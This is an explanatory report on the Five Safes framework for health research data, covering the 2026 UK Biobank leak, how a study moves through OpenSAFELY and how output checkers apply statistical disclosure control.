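Each answer is a matter of degree. A data holder considers all five together and decides whether the whole arrangement is safe enough.

### Trading one element against another

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a rare childhood cancer is more common near main roads. She needs the date of each diagnosis and the location of each child's home to within a few hundred metres. With so few cases, a neighbour could recognise a child from those two facts, so the data are far from safe. If the data holder could only send her a file, it would have to replace the homes with counties and the dates with years, which would make the study impossible.

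The holder can instead leave the records detailed and strengthen the other elements by admitting only trained researchers with an approved project, keeping the records on its own computers and checking every table before release. A public use file, by contrast, relies entirely on altering the data.

Some supporters compare the framework to the sliders on a stereo's graphic equaliser, because less safety in one area can be offset by more in another. The Bennett Institute, which develops OpenSAFELY, uses the same reasoning. It describes detailed patient records as inherently unsafe and compensates with a setting in which researchers never see them.

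### From questions to requirements

The Five Safes do not specify how much protection is enough. For many government records, the Digital Economy Act 2017 sets some of the requirements. It allows public authorities to share de-identified records for research once the UK Statistics Authority has accredited the researcher, the project and the organisation that handles the data.

Researchers need a degree with substantial statistics content, or equivalent experience, and must pass Safe Researcher Training, which covers data security, personal responsibility and how a published result can expose someone. The Bennett Institute calls it the most common accreditation programme for research environments in the UK, and OpenSAFELY also requires it. Organisations that store, link or provide access to the records must become accredited processors, which involves an outside review of their security and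 staff skills.

The Act's research power does not cover health service bodies, so access to health data developed separately. In the UK Health Data Research Alliance's *TRE Green Paper*, organisations that hold health data committed to moving from sending out extracts to using trusted research environments, with independent accreditation, monitoring and auditing. The paper added that access to existing cohorts (groups of volunteers whom a study follows for years) would not necessarily change. UK Biobank, a cohort of half a million people, kept sending out copies of its data until 2024.

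The NHS in England calls its trusted research environments "secure data environments". In 2022 the government committed to making them the default way to access NHS data for research.

In 2023, a group of universities and the Alan Turing Institute published SATRE, the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments. It lists mandatory, recommended and optional requirements for governance, computing and security, data management, and supporting functions such as training. The operator of an environment can score itself on each requirement. This is far more specific than asking whether a setting is safe, although a self-assessment is weaker evidence than an inspection by outsiders.

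Researchers who need data from several environments have often had to apply to each one. In 2025, the government and Wellcome, a medical research charity, announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service, which would provide a single route to health data in secure environments. medConfidential, which campaigns to keep patients' records confidential, has been the most persistent critic of how British health bodies apply the Five Safes. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) points out that the new service has funding for only five years.

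### Equaliser or house of cards?

*Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020), an Australian paper, criticises the framework more fundamentally, objecting first to the word "safe". Security engineers describe a system by what it would take to break it. For example, they consider a cryptographic key of a given length secure until a certain date against an attacker with certain resources. RAND's security levels for model weights work similarly. The Five Safes have no such measure. An organisation can declare its data safe without having anyone try to re-identify the people in it, and the framework gives no reason to prefer a strong technique over a weak one.

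Culnane and colleagues also criticise the framework for treating risk as fixed at the moment of approval. A file that nobody can re-identify today may become easy to re-identify next year, when someone publishes an overlapping dataset. People change too. Intelligence agencies spend heavily on vetting their employees, and some employees still betray them. Far more often, someone looks up a neighbour or a former partner out of curiosity, especially if they are unlikely to be caught.

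Culnane and colleagues mainly argue that the five elements do not compensate for one another in the way the equaliser comparison implies. They prefer to compare the elements to a house of cards, in which one failure can bring down the rest. Researchers describe their own projects, so a project's approval is only as reliable as the researcher who described it. A remote setting also relies on the user's honesty, because a dishonest user can record the screen and use software to turn the images back into data. Technical controls that work only when the user cooperates do little to offset an untrustworthy user.

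This argument is strong for remote access, where researchers can see the records, but weaker for remote execution. A LISSY user never sees a record and can photograph only results, so the setting restrains even a user who turns out to be dishonest. Culnane and colleagues also say that regular audits make people behave better, an example of a strong setting improving a weaker element. They accept that remote environments reduce the risk of losing the whole file through a stolen laptop.

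Felix Ritchie, the economist who devised the framework at the ONS, and others who defend it reply that they never intended it as a formal standard. They see it as a way of organising a decision, with "safe" as a scale for judging each element rather than a state to be reached. Laws, accreditation schemes and specifications such as SATRE can then set minimum requirements. That answer is reasonable where a data holder has adopted one of these, but the framework offers no protection where an organisation writes its own definitions under the five headings, as UK Biobank did.

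### How the UK Biobank data left

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. From 2012, approved researchers downloaded the data under a contract that required them to keep the files secure and delete them when the project ended. In 2021 UK Biobank opened an online Research Analysis Platform to all its researchers, mainly because whole genomes were too large to send out. Researchers could still download other data until mid-2024, when almost all of them had to start using the platform instead.

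On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were on sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records about individuals. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, given on 23 April, Murray (2026) said that at least one of the three seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The records did not include names, addresses or contact details. Alibaba removed the listings, and neither the company nor UK Biobank believes anyone bought the data.

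UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's account of the incident in June. The committee traced one listing to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate not registered on it had used a colleague's login to export the data. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had done the same through another registered researcher's account. The remaining listing is still partly unexplained. Its screenshot showed identifiers from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller had been supplied to a different project, in Shanghai.

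Nobody had to hack the platform to take the data out, because it let researchers download files they had created themselves so that they could take away their results. UK Biobank had marked every data file it supplied as non-downloadable, but it believes that the people involved altered the tables of volunteers' records and then exported them as though they were results. A written policy forbade this and compulsory training covered the rules, but neither staff nor software checked the contents of files before they left the platform.

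The company that runs the platform monitored it for unusual downloads, but only after they had happened. UK Biobank's own searches for leaked data also missed the listings, and the independent expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have learned of them without the tip-off. UK Biobank was better at tracing the leak than detecting it. It could tell which project had received the data by comparing screenshots and samples with its internal systems, and it banned the hospitals it held responsible.

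Much of this account relies on statements from the hospitals that UK Biobank could not verify. When the report came out, UK Biobank was still reviewing the platform's logs, and it warned that the logs might be incomplete.

### Did the framework fail?

UK Biobank says that it follows the Five Safes, and its report lists what it means by each one.

| Element | UK Biobank's version | What happened |
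|---|---|---|
| Projects | Approved health research in the public interest | The projects had approval, but outsiders misused their data |
| People | Vetted researchers | Unregistered people used colleagues' accounts |
| Settings | A contract with strict security requirements | People broke the contract, and altered files got past the platform's download block |
| Data | De-identified records | The files still described individual volunteers |
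| Outputs | Review of researchers' publications | Nobody checked files before researchers downloaded them |

Two of these definitions are unusual. medConfidential's *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* points out that the report links to a page with different definitions. On that page, a safe setting is a secure environment that prevents unauthorised use, and safe outputs are results that someone has screened and approved. A contract alone does not prevent unauthorised use, and by the time a paper is published, the researcher's files have long since left the environment. *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers' data safe*, from Our Future Health, another large British study of volunteers, uses the same five labels but defines safe outputs as an "airlock", a checkpoint that files must pass through before leaving.

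UK Biobank says that the software behind today's secure environments did not exist when it wrote its rules in 2012. That is a fair defence of the original rules, but a weak reason for keeping the same definition of safe outputs after building its own platform. In March 2026, the month before the incident, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) noted that the charity claimed to run a trusted research environment, seemingly without output checking, and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

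UK Biobank knew about the gap as well. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England that family doctors' records would not go onto the platform until it could check outputs. In February 2026 it started looking for a supplier of an automated checking system. Meanwhile, it let researchers keep using the other data without output checks, because it estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

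The incident supports the complaint by Culnane and colleagues about missing standards. The framework's fifth question covered the weakness, but nothing in the framework prevented UK Biobank from answering an easier question instead. An inspector using the usual definitions would probably have noticed the substitution. The evidence for the house of cards argument is more mixed. Shared logins did undermine the vetting of people and the approval of projects, much as Culnane and colleagues had predicted. But one strong element could have made up for several weak ones, because a reviewer who opened a supposed results file and found a row for each volunteer would have had good reason to stop it, whoever had logged in.

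### How safe were the data themselves?

UK Biobank stresses that the listed records carried no names, and that it knows of no volunteer who has been identified without actively cooperating. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes an identification made with such cooperation. A volunteer told a reporter their month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, and the reporter used these to find the volunteer's hospital diagnoses in leaked data. The volunteer cooperated only by supplying those facts, which many relatives and colleagues would already know, so the case is less reassuring than UK Biobank suggests.

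The reporter's data came from an older problem, in which some scientists mistakenly posted volunteers' records when publishing their code, as journals increasingly ask them to do. UK Biobank first found this in 2022. It later made training compulsory and built a tool that researchers must use to check their code before publishing it. medConfidential counts more than 500 such leaks and criticises the June report for leaving them out of its investigation.

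New controls on UK Biobank's platform cannot protect copies downloaded before 2024. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to take data away, and about 700 had failed to confirm that they deleted it. Roughly 200 more had exemptions from the 2024 rule, most of them until the end of 2026. UK Biobank can ban these institutions, audit them and demand deletion, but it has no technical way to get the files back.

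### What changed after April 2026

At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the whole platform on 23 April, which stopped analyses that were still running. It emailed 28,582 researchers to say that it expected to reopen in early May, which proved unrealistic. Some replied that the closure put thesis deadlines and funded projects at risk. Researchers lost access for months because UK Biobank had gone years without checking outputs.

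Collins, the charity's chief executive, later announced a gradual reopening from September (*UKB-RAP*, 2026). At first, researchers would be able to work on the platform but not download anything. Staff would begin checking a limited number of results by hand later in the year, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. Every project would get six extra months. In mid-September, users were still asking on the charity's forum when they could return.

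UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions that other people had to meet before the platform could reopen. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the government bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied with it, and each researcher's institution had to meet its own obligations, including deleting old data. The platform would also gain controls on what people could upload from untrusted sources.

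The June report is too confident in stating that an incident of this kind should no longer be possible once output checking is in place. Researchers could still lend out their logins, and someone who knows that a checker will open the file has a reason to disguise its contents. The committee describes one possible disguise, an AI model trained on volunteers' records, though it discusses this as a risk of re-identification. Such a model may be able to reproduce the records, so a researcher who exported its weights could be exporting the records too. A checker who sees only a file of numbers would find that hard to rule out.

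One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, praised the investigating committee for examining everything from internal reporting to old downloads, but medConfidential called the result "neither comprehensive nor forensic". It objected that the committee had interviewed only seven executives and two volunteers, all on one day, and that UK Biobank's own general counsel had served as the committee's secretary. The report still makes nine specific recommendations, including a dedicated security team, an outside review of security, and audits to confirm that researchers have deleted old copies.

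Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) argue in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that reviewing researchers before access is not enough. They say oversight should continue for as long as anyone uses the data, and institutions should be accountable for what happens to the data. Culnane and colleagues made a similar point in 2020 when they objected to assessing risk only once. At UK Biobank, both the projects and the institutions had passed their reviews before the trouble began.

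The government kept the framework and attached more specific expectations to it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, is guidance for government-funded holders of human genetic data on how to decide who gets access, which security requirements apply, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) summarises the approach as secure data environments, controls on international access, and security measures based on the Five Safes.

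This means outsiders will judge whether UK Biobank's platform counts as a safe setting. UK Biobank expects to be ready by the end of 2027 for NHS England to assess the platform for accreditation as a secure data environment.

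## How does a study pass through OpenSAFELY?

OpenSAFELY has two safeguards that UK Biobank's platform lacked. Researchers write their programs without seeing any patient's record, and two people check every file before it leaves the secure environment. OpenSAFELY covers the patient records of family doctors in England (general practitioners, or GPs), linked to hospital and death records. The records stay in the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two largest suppliers of health record systems to the NHS. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford builds the software that runs there, and NHS England approves the projects.

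Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPs prescribe atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, less often to women than to men of the same age. She needs only a small table, but a computer has to search millions of people's prescriptions to produce it.

### Getting permission

Until recently she could not have applied, because the original 2020 legal directions covered only COVID-19 research. New directions in 2025 opened the service to any health topic. According to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026), the first round of applications ran from February to the end of April 2026, and the charge was £25,000 per project. The wider service is still a pilot and will end on 31 March 2027 unless the government extends it, according to NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*.

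The researcher is assessed first and then the project, according to minutes published by OpenSAFELY (2026). Two groups advise on each project, one made up of GPs from the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners. In June 2026 these GPs supported a study of dementia and similar diseases but asked for more detail about a study of inappropriate medical tests, according to NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026). In August they supported four more projects, including a comparison of blood-thinning drugs in patients with kidney disease. NHS England had planned to give applicants its decision by the end of May, so some applicants apparently waited at least ten weeks longer.

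The researcher must also complete Safe Researcher Training and sign a three-year agreement. The agreement lets OpenSAFELY suspend her whole organisation for a breach and sets no limit on the organisation's liability. At this stage she has seen no patient data, but she can read descriptions of the available tables. Anyone can practise on invented records in an online tutorial before applying.

### Describing the data in ehrQL

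The researcher's first program describes the data she needs. She writes it in ehrQL, the Electronic Health Records Query Language. GPs' systems store drugs and diagnoses as codes, so she also needs a codelist, which is a file of all the codes that count as atorvastatin. OpenSAFELY has a public website where researchers build and share these lists. After a few lines that load the codelist and the tables, her definition might read:

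```
dataset = create_dataset()
age = patients.age_on("2025-01-01")
dataset.define_population((age >= 40) & (age < 80))

statins = medications.where(
    medications.dmd_code.is_in(atorvastatin_codes)
    & medications.date.is_on_or_between("2025-01-01", "2025-12-31")
)
dataset.age = age
dataset.sex = patients.sex
dataset.prescriptions = statins.count_for_patient()
```

This selects everyone aged 40 to 79 at the start of 2025 and records each person's age, sex and number of atorvastatin prescriptions that year. A full study would add other conditions, such as being registered with a practice.

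An ehrQL dataset always has one row per patient. The researcher can ask for the number of prescriptions, or the date of the first or last one, but she cannot extract a list with one row per prescription. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) explains that this restriction makes researchers decide what their analysis needs, which keeps surplus detail out of the study's file. Analysts used to starting from a full list of events have to rethink their questions. A study of blood pressure, for example, might use each patient's latest or highest reading instead of all of them.

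### Writing the analysis on dummy data

The researcher runs a single command, given in OpenSAFELY's *Generate a dummy dataset*, to turn the definition into a file of invented patients on her own computer. The file has the columns she asked for, filled with random values. She uses it to write a script in R, Python or Stata that sorts people into age groups and calculates the share of women and men in each group who received atorvastatin.

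Dummy data can confirm that a script runs, but they are little help in checking whether its answer will be right. Random values will probably give women and men similar prescribing rates whatever GPs really do. The researcher can test the definition itself by supplying dummy tables, which OpenSAFELY's *Dummy data* describes as stand-ins for the original database. She could invent a patient with one prescription in 2024 and two in 2025, then confirm that the definition counts two.

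The Bennett Institute also sees a scientific benefit. Researchers who cannot explore the real data have to plan their analysis in advance, which the institute says discourages midway changes that could bias the findings. This benefit is limited, because a researcher can look at her first real results, change the code and run it again.

She is also restricted in which methods she can use. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy* allows most established statistics, from averages to survival analysis, but bars neural networks, random forests and large language models. The ban applies even if the results will never leave the environment, although the team can grant written exceptions. The policy cites the cost of computing, the difficulty of checking the outputs and the risk to privacy. Because of the ban, OpenSAFELY's checkers largely don't have to judge exported AI models, which worried UK Biobank's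 committee. The ban also excludes some useful research. In June 2026 the GPs' advisory group questioned whether a University of Bristol project that included machine learning was compatible with the policy.

### The pipeline and its labels

A file called project.yaml lists the study's steps, called actions, and the order in which to run them. The atorvastatin study needs two actions, one to extract the dataset and one to run the R script. For each action, the researcher must name the output files and give each file one of two labels. She labels a file "highly_sensitive" if it contains rows about individual patients, and no researcher can open it. If a file contains only results about groups, such as totals or regression coefficients, she labels it "moderately_sensitive" and can then view it.

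The labels determine which part of the secure system a file goes to. OpenSAFELY's *Security* describes four levels:

| Level | What it holds | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GP records, with a pseudonymised copy for research | The supplier's staff and approved practice staff; a few Oxford developers can open the copy only |
| 2 | Pseudonymised records from other sources, such as hospital admissions and deaths | The supplier's staff and a few Oxford developers |
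| 3 | Datasets extracted for particular studies, usually with one row per patient | The same people as Level 2 |
| 4 | Results about groups, and logs of each job | The same people, plus researchers with an approved study |

The researcher chooses the labels herself, so she could mislabel a file. Automatic checks catch some of these mistakes. According to OpenSAFELY's *Warn about invalid moderately_sensitive outputs* (2023), a file labelled "moderately_sensitive" does not reach Level 4 if it is too large, or if it is a table in CSV format with a column called "patient_id". A researcher who deliberately renamed that column might get a small file of patient records past this check and read it on screen. But her code would contain evidence of what she did, and she could not take the file away unless two checkers approved it.

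### Running the code where the records are

To run the study on real records, the researcher uploads her code to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. OpenSAFELY's *GitHub repositories* describes GitHub as the only entry point to the secure server. She is not allowed to upload her own data, so unlike researchers at a US census centre, she cannot match patients to an outside file. Each time she uploads a new version of her code, an automatic test runs the whole pipeline on dummy data.

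The researcher then logs in to OpenSAFELY's jobs site, selects the actions and submits them. The request goes to the supplier's data centre, where the code runs in a Docker container, a package that includes the programming language and its add-ons in fixed versions. She can download the same package, so software differences should not cause a script that works on her own computer to fail in the data centre. The container is locked down. The system passes the study's input files to it, and she never connects to the database herself.

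Anyone can follow the job on the public site. OpenSAFELY says the site's permanent logs show who submitted each request and when, which code ran, and who released the results. An outsider who can read code can therefore check whether a study of cholesterol drugs used other parts of patients' records. Other trusted research environments typically publish only a list of approved projects.

This openness has helped win over critics. medConfidential, which campaigned against UK Biobank's arrangements, supports OpenSAFELY's privacy model and has a representative on its oversight group. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners also support it, although both objected to earlier plans for national use of GP data.

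### Why the code can be public

Unlike a researcher at a US census centre, an OpenSAFELY researcher has seen only invented patient data when she writes the first version of her code, so that version contains no facts about real patients. OpenSAFELY's conclusion that its researchers' code is certain to be safe to publish is too strong once she has seen real results, because she could type an unreleased median into the next version as a cut-off. The user agreement forbids copying such figures, but GitHub's default settings do not require a second person to review changes to the code.

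Code is public from the start unless the researcher asks to keep it private during development. She must publish it when she publishes results based on it. Even if she publishes no results, OpenSAFELY expects the code to become public within 12 months of its first run on real data, though she can ask for another 12 months of privacy. GitHub keeps old versions, so deleting a file does not remove it from the project's history. An AI lab could keep a similar history for its own staff, but it would probably not want competitors to read its research code.

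### Viewing the results in Airlock

When the job finishes, the researcher can look at the table in Airlock, a web application inside the secure environment. To reach it, she connects through an encrypted link with a second proof of identity, then opens a browser on a remote desktop. She must be in the UK, and her computer must run Windows. According to OpenSAFELY's *Level 4 server*, newer Macs cannot connect, although their owners can still write and submit code.

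Airlock lists her Level 4 files in folders. She can open the table of prescribing rates but not the dataset behind it. She can also read part of the log, the text her script produced as it ran, which helps her find out why something failed.

Logs are the main exception to the rule that researchers do not see records. A script that prints the first ten rows of a dataset writes ten patients' data into the log. OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* forbids such commands on real data, but OpenSAFELY relies on researchers to remove them before uploading their code. Since December 2025, Airlock has displayed only the last 10 kilobytes of each log, typically a few hundred lines, according to OpenSAFELY's *Truncated viewing of log files* (2025). This limits how much a researcher could see by accident, but those lines could still include some patients' rows. The rows would have no names, would come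 from a study's reduced dataset and could not be released without a check.

Until the results pass that check, the researcher may not write them down, share her screen or let a colleague look over her shoulder. Two approved researchers may discuss unreleased results by phone, but only while both are logged in and viewing them separately.

### Two checkers and a release

To take the table away, the researcher selects it in Airlock and submits a release request. She explains what the table contains, how many people it describes and how it relates to other results that someone might combine with it. She also lists the steps she has taken to protect patients, such as hiding small counts and rounding the rest.

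Files can leave only if they meet limits on size and format. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* sets a maximum of 16 megabytes per file and 5,000 rows per table. Tables must be CSV files and graphs must be in common image formats, although researchers can also release some text files and ask for other formats. OpenSAFELY encourages researchers to release the numbers behind a graph and draw it on their own computers. They can then change a label without asking for another review, and checkers find a table of counts easier to judge than a picture.

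Two checkers review the request independently. They come from research organisations, including the Bennett Institute and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and have passed an exam in the subject. Like the researcher, they can see the results but cannot open the patient records. Each checker marks every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. If a table cell describes too few people, for example, they return the request, and the researcher has to fix the table and resubmit it.

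OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* (2025) also bars results that could identify a doctor, a practice or a local authority. The GPs' advisory group has been less strict about practices. In June 2026 it said that dashboards could show figures for individual practices, but that these needed special consideration because readers might mistake poor data for poor care. Researchers who repeatedly ask for files that break the rules can lose access.

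Once both checkers approve the table, they release it to the jobs site, where the researcher's collaborators can see it. She still needs NHS England's approval to publish it, as the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025) explains.

The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* reported in February 2025 that most release requests took less than seven days to check and most individual checks took under 30 minutes. Requests therefore probably spend most of that time waiting for a checker or for the researcher's corrections. The US Census Bureau advises researchers to allow at least six weeks. But OpenSAFELY's figures date from when it was limited to COVID-19, a period of reduced demand according to its January 2026 minutes. The wait could grow if its opening to other health topics attracts many more projects.

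### How many people and projects it covers

By spring 2026, analysts from 30 organisations had used OpenSAFELY for more than 200 projects, leading to over 100 published outputs, according to OpenSAFELY (2026). There had been 181 projects in February 2025, when the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* described the data as the GP records of the whole population of England.

Records are now available for fewer people. In January 2026, OpenSAFELY listed Optum's records as temporarily closed to researchers until the company and NHS England agreed on funding. Only the records held by TPP remained available. NHS England has since paid for work to restore access. The government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2025), published a £2.27 million contract for Optum to develop a new OpenSAFELY environment, with an estimated end date of 21 December 2026. The oversight group's minutes describe the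 first contract as the initial stage of restarting the service at Optum.

Coverage also depends on which practices and patients take part. The 2025 directions legally require practices that use TPP's or Optum's software to take part, but in January 2026 just over 80% had agreed to activate the wider service. Londonwide LMCs' *OpenSAFELY data extraction*, written for GPs, explains that studies by default exclude patients who have registered an objection with their practice to sharing their record beyond their own care.

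The tools also work on other kinds of data. In early 2026, pilot projects were using them on data from ten English schools and in an American data centre with the team behind the Global Burden of Disease study.

### What OpenSAFELY makes difficult

Some errors appear only when the code runs on real records. A file that is tiny with dummy data may exceed the size limit with millions of patients, or an age group that always had people in the dummy data may be empty in the real data. The researcher reads the end of the log, guesses at the cause, changes the script and submits it again. If the cause is earlier in the log, she can ask support staff to show her more of it. If someone has to look at the dataset itself, only the few staff with Level 3 access can do it.

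Running the same code a few weeks later can produce slightly different counts from those already released, because TPP's data are refreshed weekly, patients change practices, and doctors add old diagnoses to patients' records. Checkers may then refuse to release the new table, since comparing it with the earlier one could expose the few patients who account for the difference. OpenSAFELY advises researchers to round their results and to finish the analysis before requesting a release.

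New users may also have to learn unfamiliar tools. A medical statistician may know R well but have never used GitHub, ehrQL or a container. OpenSAFELY pairs each new outside user with a co-pilot, an experienced researcher who helps with everything from writing the first lines of code to making sure the final tables don't identify patients. Co-pilots hold regular calls and may program alongside the new user. They gradually step back, but some help continues until the project ends or later. This support takes a good deal of experienced researchers' time, and an AI lab that asked its staff to work this way would have to provide that time too.

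OpenSAFELY is least suitable for research that depends on reading individual records. The GP data contain only coded entries, without doctors' free-text notes, letters or images, and researchers cannot open an unusual record to find out what happened. The GPs' advisory group described how this affects a London Borough of Camden project on end-of-life care. Practices used to receive a payment for keeping a register of palliative care patients, but the payment ended in 2025/26. A missing code may therefore mean that a patient received no palliative care, or only that nobody coded it. A researcher with the full notes could sometimes tell which, but Camden's analysts can count only patients whose records contain a code.

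## How does an output checker decide what may leave?

An OpenSAFELY checker has to judge, without opening any patient records, whether a reader could learn something confidential from a table. Statisticians call this statistical disclosure control. Eurostat's *Understanding output checking* gives two examples of what it should prevent. A table might show that a person with unusual characteristics has a rare illness, or that everyone in a group of survey respondents has taken illegal drugs.

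### Rules for a single result

Most checkers start from a few numerical rules. A training presentation from KonsortSWD, a German research data consortium, lists four. Each table cell should describe more than ten people or firms, and no contributor should account for half of a cell's total. No more than 90% of a group should fall into one category, and a regression should have more than ten degrees of freedom.

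The minimum count makes it harder to recognise people in a table. If a table shows one woman under 30 with lung cancer in a village, her neighbours may know who she is. If it shows two, each can identify the other. The minimum applies to actual respondents, because in a survey where each respondent represents 500 people, a cell of "500 people" may describe only one. Ten is a convention, and some data holders, including those using DataSHIELD, set a lower limit. *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, uses five as its example.

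Large counts can also reveal too much. If all 40 factory workers who answered a survey said they used drugs, anyone who knows that a particular worker took part also knows that worker's answer. The 90% limit prevents this. Zeros can be a problem too. If a table shows that nobody in a district earned more than a certain sum, it reveals an upper limit on every resident's income.

Business data need dominance rules, because one company can be far larger than the rest. Suppose a table gives total sales of £100 million for the twelve breweries in a county. The largest sold £60 million, the second £35 million and the other ten £5 million between them. The table passes the minimum count, but the second brewery can subtract its own sales from the total and conclude that the largest sold at most £65 million, which is only 8% above the true figure.

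The NK rule limits the combined share of the few largest firms. The p% rule requires the small firms' combined sales to be at least a certain percentage of the largest firm's, because those sales blur the second firm's estimate. SACRO, a free toolkit for output checking, sets default limits of 90% for the two largest firms' share and 10% for the p% rule, which the data holder can change (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022, *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*). The brewery table fails both rules, but the rules can give different results. If the two largest breweries had sold £48 million and £44 million, the table would pass the p% rule and KonsortSWD's limit of half the total, but fail the NK rule.

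For regressions, checkers look at the residual degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. A model with eleven coefficients and eleven people has none. It will normally fit every person's value exactly, so anyone who knows a person's characteristics can calculate, say, their pay. Requiring at least ten degrees of freedom stops researchers from exporting data in the form of an equation. Most real studies pass easily. Preen and colleagues' example has 811 observations and four coefficients, which leaves 807 degrees of freedom.

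### Why hiding one number means hiding others

When a cell fails a rule, the researcher can merge it with another category, round it or hide it. Hiding it, known as suppression, is harder than it sounds. Suppose a researcher counts the patients taking a certain drug in three districts:

| District | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 31 | 45 | 80 |
| Central | 22 | 38 | 50 | 110 |
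| South | 19 | 26 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 45 | 95 | 150 | 290 |

The 4 is too small to publish. The Irish statistics office calls hiding such a cell primary suppression. Its guide, *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* by Linehan and Dineen, uses minimum counts and the two dominance rules to decide which cells to hide. But if the researcher hides only the 4, a reader can recover it by subtracting 31 and 45 from the row total of 80. So she must also hide another cell in the row, such as the 31. The reader then knows only that the two hidden numbers add up to 35.

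The column totals cause the same problem, since 45 minus 22 and 19 is also 4. She must hide another number in each of the two affected columns, and the simplest way is to take both from the same row:

| District | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | hidden | hidden | 45 | 80 |
| Central | 22 | 38 | 50 | 110 |
| South | hidden | hidden | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 45 | 95 | 150 | 290 |

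The totals now allow any number from 0 to 23 in the first cell. A reader who knows that the limit is ten can work out that the small count belongs to the under-40s in either the North or the South, but not which one. This protection requires hiding three harmless numbers as well. CBS's *Statistical Disclosure Control*, a glossary from the Dutch statistics office, calls this complementary or secondary suppression and advises choosing the pattern that loses the least information. Here, that means hiding the South's figures instead of Central's, and the middle age group's instead of the oldest's, because that pattern hides the fewest patients.

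Rounding can make those three numbers safe to publish. If the researcher hides the 4 and rounds everything else to the nearest five, including the totals, subtraction gives 5. But each rounded figure could be off by up to two, so the true count could be anything from 0 to 11, and the reader learns little except that it was too small to publish. Rounding also makes every figure slightly inaccurate, and rows do not always add up to their totals.

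### When a checker may overrule the rules

An agency can treat these rules as hard limits. *Quantitative Data* says this suits official statistics and remote job services such as LISSY and microdata.no, because everyone gets the same treatment and software can apply the rules. In most British research environments, which are "principles-based", the checker instead treats the numbers as rules of thumb and may approve a result that breaks one or refuse a result that meets them all.

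A researcher who wants an exception has to show that the result is important and reveals nothing confidential, and that the request is unusual. Preen and colleagues give the example of a table showing no cases of cancer of a particular organ among people born without that organ. Software that treats every zero as a risk would block the table, although nobody could learn anything from that zero.

Checkers also need to be able to refuse a result that passes every test, because it can still be harmful. Suppose a regression predicts the sales of 5,000 firms and includes a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for only one of them. The model has thousands of degrees of freedom, so it passes a test of them. But in an ordinary regression, the coefficient for that variable adjusts to fit the one firm, so the model reproduces that firm's sales exactly. A checker can spot this by reading the list of variables.

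Judgement takes time and training, so many checkers apply the rules of thumb first and then look closely at whatever fails. KonsortSWD's presentation recommends setting the thresholds high so that software or less experienced staff can handle the first stage, even though some safe results will fail it. But results like the regression above may pass the first stage and never get a close look.

To keep judgements consistent, checkers group results by type. Ritchie (2007) proposed separating safe classes of output from unsafe ones. A checker can normally release a safe output, such as a regression coefficient, as it stands, but a researcher who wants to release an unsafe one, such as a table of counts, has to show that it is harmless. The SACRO project later refined this into 14 groups, called statbarns. The statistics in each group are mathematically similar, carry the same risks and need the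 same remedies. For example, pie charts and histograms both belong with frequency tables because they display counts.

The project has classified 12 of the 14 groups, half as safe and half as unsafe. The safe ones include hypothesis tests, regression coefficients and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The unsafe ones include totals, averages, survival tables, maximums and medians. In a group with an odd number of people, the median is one person's actual value. Linked tables and cluster analysis have not yet been classified. "Safe" here refers to a single result, and DataSHIELD's experience with means and covariances shows that combining results can change whether they are safe.

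### How often checkers get it wrong

Statistics Denmark's *SDC Output checking* names two mistakes a checker can make, releasing an unsafe result and refusing a safe one, but gives no rate for either. Published evidence appears to be lacking on how often checkers make these mistakes or how often two checkers disagree about the same table. OpenSAFELY could help fill this gap because two people grade every file independently. The Bennett Institute's account of the process reports how long checks take but not how often the grades differ.

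Complaints are a poor guide to how often checkers make mistakes. A researcher whose safe table is rejected will probably object, but nobody may ever notice an unsafe table that gets through. A data holder could measure how often checkers miss unsafe tables by slipping tables with known faults into the queue and counting how many they catch.

### What SACRO automates

Older checking software examines finished tables, which someone must first describe to it. That effort is worthwhile for a statistical office that publishes the same tables every year, but rarely for a researcher. SACRO checks a result as the researcher's program produces it, while the underlying records are still available. The researcher types "acro" in front of an ordinary command in Python, R or Stata, and the software produces the usual table along with a list of the cells that break a rule. In one demonstration, SACRO hid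 seven of the 24 cells in a table of average grant income.

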